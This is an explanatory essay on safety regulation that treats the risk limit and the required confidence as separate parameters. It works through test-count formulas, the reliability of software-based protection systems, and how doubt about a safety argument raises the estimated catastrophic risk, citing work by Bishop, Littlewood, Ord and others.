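# Risk Tolerance and Standard of Proof as Separate Parameters of Safety Regulation

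## What is the difference between how safe and how sure?

Safety regulators nearly always have to decide whether a technology may operate before anyone knows exactly how dangerous it is. For example, a rule might cover the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Under this rule, the system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs it to act), and the operator must show this with 99% confidence.

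The two numbers in that rule measure different things. One in 1,000 is how often the machine fails, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand. The 99% is how strong the evidence must be before the people judging the machine treat it as good enough. A regulator can change either number without changing the other. It could require one failure in 10,000 at the same 99%, or keep one in 1,000 and accept 90%.

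Risk tolerance is the level of risk a decision-maker is willing to accept. Stated as a number, it is a risk limit. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker treats the risk as within tolerance. Stated as a number, it is the required confidence.

Many rules don't state how safe something must be, how sure regulators must be that it is that safe, or both. Risk is continuous but "safe" is a yes-or-no word, so regulators apply a threshold of tolerable risk, which they often never write down, as Paoli and Wiles (2015) point out in *Key Analytical Capabilities of a Best-in-Class Regulator*. Rules specify the required confidence even less often. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) found safety standards "generally silent" about it. Their example is IEC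 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Its 2000 edition tied each safety level to a failure probability but gave no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system had reached that level. British regulators have long held that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group on computers in nuclear plants discussed a companion principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

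A regulator cannot determine the risk limit by testing. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts risk only in return for some benefit, and only if the same benefit isn't available more safely. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, agrees but sees why regulators still want a fixed limit. It would settle the value questions once, so that technical staff could check compliance mechanically. A limit alone is not enough for that, because two inspectors who apply the same limit to the same half-convincing test record can still reach opposite verdicts if nobody has told them how convincing the record must be.

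### Who has to prove it, and what happens in the meantime

People often confuse the standard of proof with the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and so who loses if it falls short. Suppose the evidence leaves an assessor 60% sure that a protection system meets the limit. If the operator must show with 99% confidence that the system meets the limit, the operator loses. If the regulator must show with 99% confidence that it doesn't, the regulator loses, because the assessor is only 40% sure of that. The outcome depends on who bears the burden, even though the limit and the required confidence are the same in both cases.

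The burden can also shift as evidence comes in. Under Fischhoff's proposal, a technology's benefits would have to outweigh its risks for every member of society. If a technology failed this test, there would be an extra burden either to give people a better balance of benefits and risks or to justify an exemption. Once it passed, the burden would move to citizens who wanted a stricter standard.

The default outcome, which holds while evidence is lacking, is also distinct from the burden of proof. It usually follows the burden, so if the operator must prove safety, the plant stays shut until it does. But a regulator can put the burden on the operator and still let an existing plant run for two years while the operator carries out tests. Paoli and Wiles sketch a case in which the default decides nearly everything. A regulator requires six bolts on new installations of some piece of equipment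 but lets older installations keep four, with a yearly check for corrosion. Nobody ever estimated the risk with four bolts. The older equipment stays in service because it was already there, because retrofitting it would be disruptive, and because of a qualitative argument that inspection keeps the risk tolerable.

### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

The two numbers correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Even if someone knew for certain that a protection system fails once in 1,000 demands, they could not say which demand it would fail on. Bishop and colleagues describe this as uncertainty "in the world", and the technical term is aleatory uncertainty. In practice, nobody knows the failure rate for certain either. This uncertainty in what people know about the world is called epistemic uncertainty.

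The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than it sounds. Software that fails in some exact set of circumstances will fail every time those circumstances recur, so nothing inside the program is random. Bishop and colleagues locate the randomness in the circumstances, because no one knows beforehand which inputs trigger a failure or when they will occur. The distinction matters to a regulator because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, note that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but with aleatory uncertainty it only improves the estimate of the odds and doesn't reduce the variability. A regulator who wants the protection system to fail less often therefore needs someone to change the system or its operating conditions, while one who wants to be surer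 of how often it fails needs someone to study it.

Paoli and Wiles apply this to regulators, who they say pursue both goals and don't always notice which one an activity serves. An agency reduces risk when it bans a chemical from consumer products. When it later samples products to check that the ban has worked, it reduces hardly any risk, because it expects to find none of the chemical. The sampling turns "a low risk" into "a risk that is known to be low". That is worth paying for, but Paoli and Wiles warn that pressure to keep confirming a low risk can draw money away from larger risks that everyone already knows about.

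Kaplan and Garrick put both kinds of uncertainty into one description. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. A person about to toss a coin can ask how likely the next toss is to come up heads, and a single number answers that. They can also ask what percentage of 10,000 tosses will be heads. Someone who isn't sure the coin is fair can answer only with a spread of possible percentages, some more credible than others, which Kaplan and Garrick call a probability of frequency. Averaging over the spread gives the chance of heads on the next toss, but the spread can't be recovered from that single number.

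They needed the idea because people kept asking analysts how confident they were in their risk estimates. If an estimate is already a degree of belief, the question seems to be how confident the analyst is in her own confidence, which looks unanswerable. If the estimate is about a frequency, the question makes sense, and she can reply, for instance, that she is 90% confident that accidents above a certain size happen no more often than some stated rate.

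Uncertainty about the value of a probability is second-order uncertainty. Suppose an assessor studies a protection system and comes to the following view of its failure rate:

| Possible failure rate | How credible the assessor finds it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 70% |
| 1 in 2,000 demands | 25% |
| 1 in 100 demands | 5% |

The assessor is 95% confident that the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The system fails the rule at the start of this section, even though its most probable failure rate is a tenth of the limit. The same table supports other statements, such as 70% confidence in a limit of 1 in 5,000. Each statement is a claim-confidence pair, which combines a bound on the risk with the confidence that the true risk is no higher than that bound. Bishop and colleagues write this as Prob(*P* ≤ *y*) = 1 − *x*, where *P* is the unknown failure rate, *y* is the bound and 1 − *x*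 is the confidence. They add that experts find it hard to give even one or two such pairs, let alone the whole spread.

Sometimes an expert cannot honestly give a probability spread or a plausible range. Kutej and Rass use the term ignorance for cases where the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown, so neither kind of estimate means much. For a similar problem, Kaplan and Garrick would add a category for accidents nobody has thought of and estimate its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. That is reasonable for equipment with thousands of years of combined operation. A new technology has only a short clean record, so the estimate will depend mostly on what the assessor already believed.

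### What "99% confident" means

Statisticians use "confidence" in a narrower sense than degree of belief, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a system passes the reactor rule by completing a long run of tests without a failure (4,602 demands, in the example that Bishop and colleagues give). A system that fails once in 1,000 demands would complete such a run only about 1% of the time, so the statistical confidence level is 99%. That figure describes how well the test catches bad systems. The proportion of bad systems among those that pass also depends on how many of the systems tested were bad.

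Suppose there are 1,000 systems of two types. The unacceptable ones fail just over once in 1,000 demands, and the acceptable ones fail once in 10,000.

| Systems submitted | Unacceptable systems that pass | Acceptable systems that pass | Unacceptable share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 unacceptable, 100 acceptable | 9 | 63 | 12.5% |
| 100 unacceptable, 900 acceptable | 1 | 568 | 0.2% |

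The test is identical in both rows, but an assessor who knows that most submissions are poor should be only 87.5% sure of a system that has passed, while one who knows that most are good should be well above 99% sure. Bishop and colleagues interpret their own result as a belief that there is a 0.01 probability the failure rate is worse than the limit, which requires a starting view. If the assessor begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the two senses of confidence happen to give almost the same figure here, but with another starting view they differ.

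An assessor's degree of belief must also account for doubts that the test calculation leaves out. The 99% holds only if the tests resemble real operation and the testers notice every failure. If the assessor sees a 5% chance that one of these assumptions is wrong, and would learn nothing from the tests in that case, their degree of belief may be as low as 94%. The assessor has to use judgement to estimate that 5%, because no formula supplies it.

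From here on, "confidence" means degree of belief, and "statistical confidence" keeps its full name. A drawback of this choice is that beliefs differ between people, while test results don't. Kaplan and Garrick thought this drawback smaller than it looks. They define probability by comparison with a lottery, so being 63.2% sure of something means being as sure of it as of drawing one of the 632 lowest numbers from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. They also hold that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but real experts seldom have exactly the same evidence, which is one reason regulators care about who does the assessing.

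### What each number decides

The risk limit determines which systems are acceptable. A system that really fails once in 2,000 demands is acceptable under a limit of 1 in 1,000 but not under a limit of 1 in 10,000, and no amount of evidence changes that. The required confidence affects how often an unacceptable system is approved by mistake, not which systems are acceptable. If an assessor is well calibrated, so that things she is 99% sure of turn out true 99% of the time, then a regulator who approves systems only when she is at least 99% sure they meet the limit should expect at most about one in 100 approvals to be mistaken.

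A regulator can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a system that is safe enough, and a stricter standard of proof makes this more common. In the example above, about 37% of the acceptable systems fail the test, because a system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a fair chance of failing at least once in several thousand. The regulator rejects these systems for lack of proof, although they are as safe as the ones that pass.

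Requiring a given level of confidence does not restrict how bad a mistaken approval can be. The assessor who was 95% confident that the limit was met assigned the other 5% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 100. If she had assigned it to a rate of 1 in 900, she would have been just as confident that the limit was met, but a mistaken approval would have been much less serious.

### Two institutions that keep the scales apart

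The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has its authors use separate terms for likelihood and confidence. IPCC (2010) describes an earlier practice in which confidence concerned whether the underlying data, models or analyses were correct, and likelihood concerned whether specific outcomes would occur. The current system dates from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Its likelihood scale has seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Its confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and authors choose a level by weighing the quality and consistency of the evidence and the agreement among experts.

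The guidance warns authors not to treat confidence as a probability or as statistical confidence. It also forbids using "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to mean that nobody knows. An author can justify writing 50% for the toss of a fair coin, but not for an outcome nobody knows anything about.

IPCC authors usually report only one of the two scales. They may leave out the confidence level when they give a probability if their confidence is high or very high, so a probability given alone implies a minimum standard of proof that the reader has to know about. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, records complaints that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

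US intelligence agencies make a similar separation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) requires analysts to explain how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. The directive has seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). It also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, presumably because a hurried reader may confuse the two.

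Both institutions report where the evidence stands; they do not set safety rules. A regulator who wanted to act on such a report would still have to choose a maximum acceptable likelihood of harm and a minimum acceptable level of confidence. The minimum confidence would be hard to set on the American scale, because the directive gives percentages for every likelihood term but none for confidence. National Intelligence University (2024) reports that analysts and agencies have used the term "confidence" inconsistently because ICD 203 did not define confidence levels.

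## What does it cost in evidence to tighten each parameter?

The simplest way to show that a protection system meets a risk limit is to set a number of test demands in advance and require the system to handle all of them. The number of tests depends on both the risk limit and the required confidence, but tightening the limit adds far more tests than raising the confidence.

Call the limit *p* and the confidence *C*. A system that fails with probability *p* on each demand handles a single demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*. If the demands are independent of one another, it handles *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a worse system has a smaller chance than that. The tester wants an unacceptable system to pass no more than a fraction 1 − *C* of the time, so *n* has to be large enough that

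(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 2,995 tests at 95% and 4,603 at 99%. Strictly, *C* is statistical confidence. The 4,602 that Bishop and colleagues give is one test lower because it matches a 99% degree of belief, with every failure rate equally likely at the start.

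| Risk limit | 50% confidence | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tests, because the failures being looked for turn up less often. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests and cuts the remaining doubt to a fifth. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, about 2,300 extra tests divide the doubt by ten, whether the regulator starts from 90% or 99.9% confidence. This is because each test without a failure multiplies the chance that an unacceptable system would have passed every test so far by at most 0.999, and these reductions compound.

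The same proportions appear in an advisory annex to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). For existing software to qualify for the safety level that covers failure probabilities from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, the annex lists 4,600 failure-free demands at 99% confidence, or 3,000 at 95%. Each higher level needs ten times as many as the one below.

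### One test record, many claims

The formula also works in reverse. Given 4,602 clean tests, an assessor can choose any confidence and calculate the limit that the tests support:

| Confidence | Failure rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 5 in 10,000 |
| 95% | 6.5 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.5 in 1,000 |

All five claims rest on the same evidence, but the bound in the last row is ten times the bound in the first. A developer who reports only that testing supports a failure rate of 1.5 in 10,000 has chosen the lowest bound and omitted that it holds with just 50% confidence. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, points out that any claim can be made with some level of confidence. He asked his audience whether they would fly in a plane if the regulator were 0.1% confident that its flight control software met the required failure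 rate.

Because the two numbers trade off in this way, "stricter" has no single meaning. A rule of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence requires 4,603 clean tests, while a rule of 1 in 10,000 at 50% requires 6,932, so the 50% rule is stricter when measured in clean tests. A system with 5,000 clean tests and no other evidence would satisfy the 99% rule but fail the 50% one.

Different evidence can reverse which rule is harder to meet. The assessor in the earlier example was 70% sure that a system met a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 95% sure that it met a limit of 1 in 1,000. The system passes the rule that requires 50% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 limit but fails the rule that requires 99% confidence in the 1 in 1,000 limit. One rule is stricter than another regardless of the evidence only if it tightens one number without loosening the other.

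### What good systems pay

Requiring more confidence also makes it harder for developers to get safe enough systems approved, a burden that test counts don't capture. A system whose failure rate is just under the limit of 1 in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of passing 4,602 tests, so its developer would be foolish to submit it. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must fail no more than about once in 44,000 demands, a rate 44 times lower than the limit. That factor depends on the required confidence, not the limit, and is 28 at 95% confidence and 66 at 99.9%.

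Much of this waste comes from requiring zero failures. If the rule allowed one failure in about 6,640 tests, a system exactly at the limit would still pass only 1% of the time, but a system about 12.5 times better than the limit would pass 90% of the time. The regulator would get the same protection, and the developer would run 44% more tests but need a much smaller safety margin.

Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how these risks are related when a test runs until the system has failed a set number of times. They compare a good system with one that fails ten times as often, and hold the producer's risk at 5%. If the test stops at the first failure, the consumer's risk is about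 50%. Running it until the third failure cuts the consumer's risk to about 2% but triples the expected testing time.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation authorities want some flight-critical equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this limit is defensible because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. To show with 99% confidence that the equipment meets the limit, a tester would need 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years with a single copy of the equipment. Lowering the required confidence to 50% would still leave about 79,000 years of testing, so relaxing the standard of proof does not make the test feasible when the limit is this low.

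Running many copies at once doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait was 114 years. They added that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and with ten the expected wait is about 114,000 years.

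According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The record doesn't justify much more optimism. If a regulator needs even odds of a million failure-free hours and the developer can test for only a thousand, the regulator has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. That belief may be justified, but only by something other than the tests.

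Both papers examine what that something could be. One candidate is the way a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on fewer than 0.1% with six removed. They extended the trend until the program would be reliable enough for the ten-hour flight. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that point, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

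Redundancy looks more promising, but somebody has to show that the redundant parts fail independently. In one design, three teams each write a version of the program, and the system acts on a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and a tester who took this as proof of independence would rate the system about 300 times safer than it is. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

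A developer's track record provides only limited evidence that its next system will be good enough. If a development method has produced a good enough system ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a chance of 11 in 12 that it will do so again. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the eleventh project resembles the first ten.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows that operating history from an earlier version of a system can greatly reduce the failure-free running that a new version needs, provided the assessor has good grounds to think the new version is no worse. The grounds are strong if engineers have only added an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too. They are weaker after a bug fix, because a fix occasionally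 introduces a new bug.

The lowest failure rate that can be demonstrated differs between systems and shifts with technology, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They were replying to writers who had credited them with the view that nobody can demonstrate failure rates below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and they said they had never proposed such a figure. Faster computers had already shifted the limit by making very long simulated tests practical, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the tests themselves.

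### Doubts that more tests don't remove

The failure-free test formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real operation, and that the testers recognise every failure. Daniels and Tudor give examples of how software can violate the first two assumptions. A program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run will complete 65,535 runs correctly and is then certain to fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could have started on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without failure before failing on 29 February 2020.

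Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models don't give trustworthy results. Some engineers reject probabilities for software design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini think this goes too far, since people who distrust the numbers still need some way to argue that their preferred methods lead to fewer accidents. Testers could have caught the counter bug by starting runs from many different counter values, and the leap-day bug by varying the date. But the examples support the narrower conclusion that testers can't list every hidden condition of this kind, and that repeating the same tests won't reveal the ones they missed.

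Doubt about whether testers would recognise a failure has a stranger effect. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a system fails once in 10,000 demands, which is acceptable, and a 10% chance that it fails just over once in 1,000, which isn't. She also sees a 5% chance that the test equipment is broken and will report success whatever happens. Every test comes back clean. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence that the system is acceptable changes as follows:

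| Clean tests | Confidence that the system is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 4,602 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 91% |

Her confidence peaks at about 99% and then falls back towards its starting level. Even an acceptable system should fail about five times in 50,000 tests, so if she sees no failures in that many, the equipment is probably broken, in which case she has learned nothing about the system.

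Littlewood found the same pattern in a fuller model of a safety argument. With one plausible-looking set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 tests without a failure reduced an assessor's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. The fall was steeper because, under those beliefs, more doubt about whether the results were judged correctly also meant more doubt about the system. He was unsure how often this would happen in practice but saw no good reason to rule it out.

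*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies doubt about whether test results are independent. Its model has two parameters, the probability that the system fails on a demand and the probability that one failure immediately follows another. If the second is high, failures come in clusters with long failure-free stretches between them. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall, but 90% of failures are immediately followed by another. By the paper's formula, a tester needs about 46,000 failure-free tests to rule out such a system with 99% confidence, compared with about 4,600 if the tests were independent. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the later ones, so a million tests provide no more evidence than one.

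An assessor who knew how strongly failures cluster could run the extra tests needed to allow for it. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors who don't know. Each begins between 60% and 83% confident that a system meets a failure limit of 1 in 10,000, and allows a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they are unusually spread out. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with each assessor's beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, it rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, whereas an assessor who assumed independence would approach certainty. The possibility that failures are spread out makes no visible difference. The fall is due to the possibility of clustering, which would let a bad system produce a long clean record.

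The fall to zero is partly a product of their method, which assigns the 5% doubt where it has the worst effect, to systems that miss the limit. They also report preliminary results suggesting that the gap narrows greatly if the assessor gives some weight to the software having no faults at all, because a perfect system would explain a spotless record as well as broken equipment does. Still, a regulator who raises the required confidence from 99% to 99.9% cannot assume that the developer will meet it with 50% more tests. If the assessor has a 1% doubt about the test equipment, the developer may do better to spend the money planting known faults in the software to see whether the equipment catches them.

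### The regulator's problem

Testing is only one of the things a regulator can require. It can also call for a safer design, a different operating procedure or more research into the hazard. Let *x* be a package of such measures, *R*(*x*) the uncertain risk that remains once they are in place, and *R*₀ the risk limit. The regulator's problem is then to

choose *x* to minimise cost(*x*), subject to Prob(*R*(*x*) ≤ *R*₀) ≥ *C*

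A package can satisfy the condition either by lowering the whole range of possible risks or by narrowing the range so that less of it lies above the limit. Which is cheaper depends on the hazard. *Efficient Regulation of Environmental Health Risks* (Lichtenberg and Zilberman, 1988) analyses this kind of choice for contaminants whose spread and toxicity are uncertain. It finds that regulators should emphasise average performance more as uncontrollable uncertainty grows. For the condition above, this means that if nobody can find out how toxic a chemical is to humans, narrowing the other uncertainties achieves little, and the regulator has to lower the whole range.

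They also find that greater aversion to uncertainty can make average performance worse. In a made-up example, a water authority has to keep the lifetime risk from a contaminant below 1 in 10,000. A new treatment costs $1 million a year and has a 96% chance of reducing the risk to 1 in a million and a 4% chance of leaving it at 1 in 2,000. Blending the supply with cleaner water costs $2 million a year and is known to give a risk of 1 in 12,500.

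If the authority has to be 95% confident, both options qualify and it picks the treatment, which is cheaper. If it has to be 99% confident, only blending qualifies. The average risk under the treatment, over its two possible outcomes, is about 1 in 48,000. By requiring more confidence, the authority pays twice as much for an average risk nearly four times higher, but it removes the 4% chance of a risk five times over the limit.

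## How does doubt about a risk estimate add to the risk?

An unlikely but serious possibility can account for most of the average risk, as it did for the water authority's new treatment. The same is true for the assessor who gave 70% credence to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 25% to 1 in 2,000 and 5% to 1 in 100. Multiplying each rate by its credence and adding the results gives an average risk of about 1 in 1,440. This is about seven times the rate she thinks most likely, and 72% of it comes from the rate she thinks least likely.

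The average risk is the probability she should assign to a failure on the next demand, allowing for both chance and her uncertainty about the true failure rate. Here the average is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the system fails a rule that requires 99% confidence that the risk is within that limit. Whether she should base her decision on the average is a separate question.

The calculation uses the law of total probability. Let *X* be a disaster and *A* the event that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound. Then

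P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The average risk is the risk if the argument is right plus the risk if it is wrong, each weighted by the probability of that case. A risk report normally gives only the first of these risks, P(*X* | *A*).

### When the estimate is tiny

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying the two adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The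 same doubts would barely change an estimate of 10%.

Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true error rate is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. However, Ord and colleagues accept that physics may be less prone to error than applied fields.

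Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The closest data Ord's team found on calculation errors came from hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

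The main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of it turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

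The safety argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. This was a flaw, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The case supports the claim that experts miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

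The result therefore depends heavily on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which hardly anyone has evidence about. If the reader in the first example puts it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average risk falls from one in a million to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues show that a reader can't take a one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, but their formula doesn't supply a replacement estimate.

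Ord and colleagues work backwards from a risk limit. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the LHC's safety report has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

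Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. They also answer the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They apply the argument to their own paper too. Someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

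Doubt of this kind never disappears, but independent arguments reduce it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless, and all three have to fail before the Earth is in danger. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Third, if they do neither, either they should grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

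Their paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small makes the first term of the formula negligible, so the average risk depends almost entirely on how likely the arguments are to fail together.

### The worst case behind a claim

Engineers usually work with less extreme limits, but their doubts are larger. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for its protection software. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning was roughly that being reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 made it possible to claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as true.

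Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculate how confident the experts would have to be for this to work. Suppose an expert is 1 − *x* sure that a system's failure probability is below *y*, and can't say anything more. Her average risk depends on how her belief is spread above and below *y*, so they assume the worst spread that fits what she has said:

1. Below *y*, the failure probability can be at most *y*, so all of the 1 − *x* goes at *y*.
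2. Above *y*, it can be at most 1, which means a system that fails every time, so all of the *x* goes at 1.
3. The average is then (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, or *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The expert's average risk can't exceed this bound, whatever her full beliefs are. When *x* and *y* are both small, *xy* is negligible, so the bound is roughly the claimed failure rate plus the doubt. A 1% doubt therefore adds about one failure per 100 demands to the bound, however low the claimed rate is. Under the reactor rule, an assessor who is exactly 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 would approve the system, but her average risk could be as high as about 1 in 91.

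To guarantee an average risk of at most 1 in 1,000, the expert needs one of the following pairs, or something stronger:

| Failure probability is no higher than | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| 0 (the system never fails) | 99.9% |

The Sizewell reasoning therefore requires 99.91% confidence in a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is much more than "reasonably confident". Making the claim stronger hardly helps, because even an expert who thinks the system is perfect must be 99.9% sure of it. For an average risk of 1 in 100,000, she would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would claim to be that sure, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

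### What a few tests change

The bound allows for a system that fails on every demand, but a single success rules that out. Bishop and colleagues work out the new worst case after *n* demands without a failure, assuming that the tests are realistic and that the testers would notice any failure. All of the 1 − *x* still goes at *y*. The *x* now goes at a failure probability *z* between *y* and 1, chosen to make the average risk after the tests as high as possible:

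average risk = [*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*]

If *z* is very high, the system would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so its weight in the average nearly vanishes. If *z* is very low, it adds little to the average. After 50 clean tests, the worst value is about 1 in 50. For an expert who claims a failure probability of at most 0.0005, the bounds are:

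| Clean tests | Bound if she began 90% confident | Bound if she began 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00128 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.000504 |

If an expert is initially 99% confident in a claimed failure rate of 0.0005, 50 tests cut the bound from about 21 times that rate to 15% above it. Showing the same rate with 99% statistical confidence from tests alone would take about 9,200 tests. Fifty are enough here because the expert was already confident for other reasons, such as the quality of the design, so the tests only have to rule out very unreliable systems.

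This makes gradual deployment attractive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer deploys the cars in stages to limit the early risk, and each period of safe driving supports a stronger prediction about the next.

### Why the worst case may be too harsh

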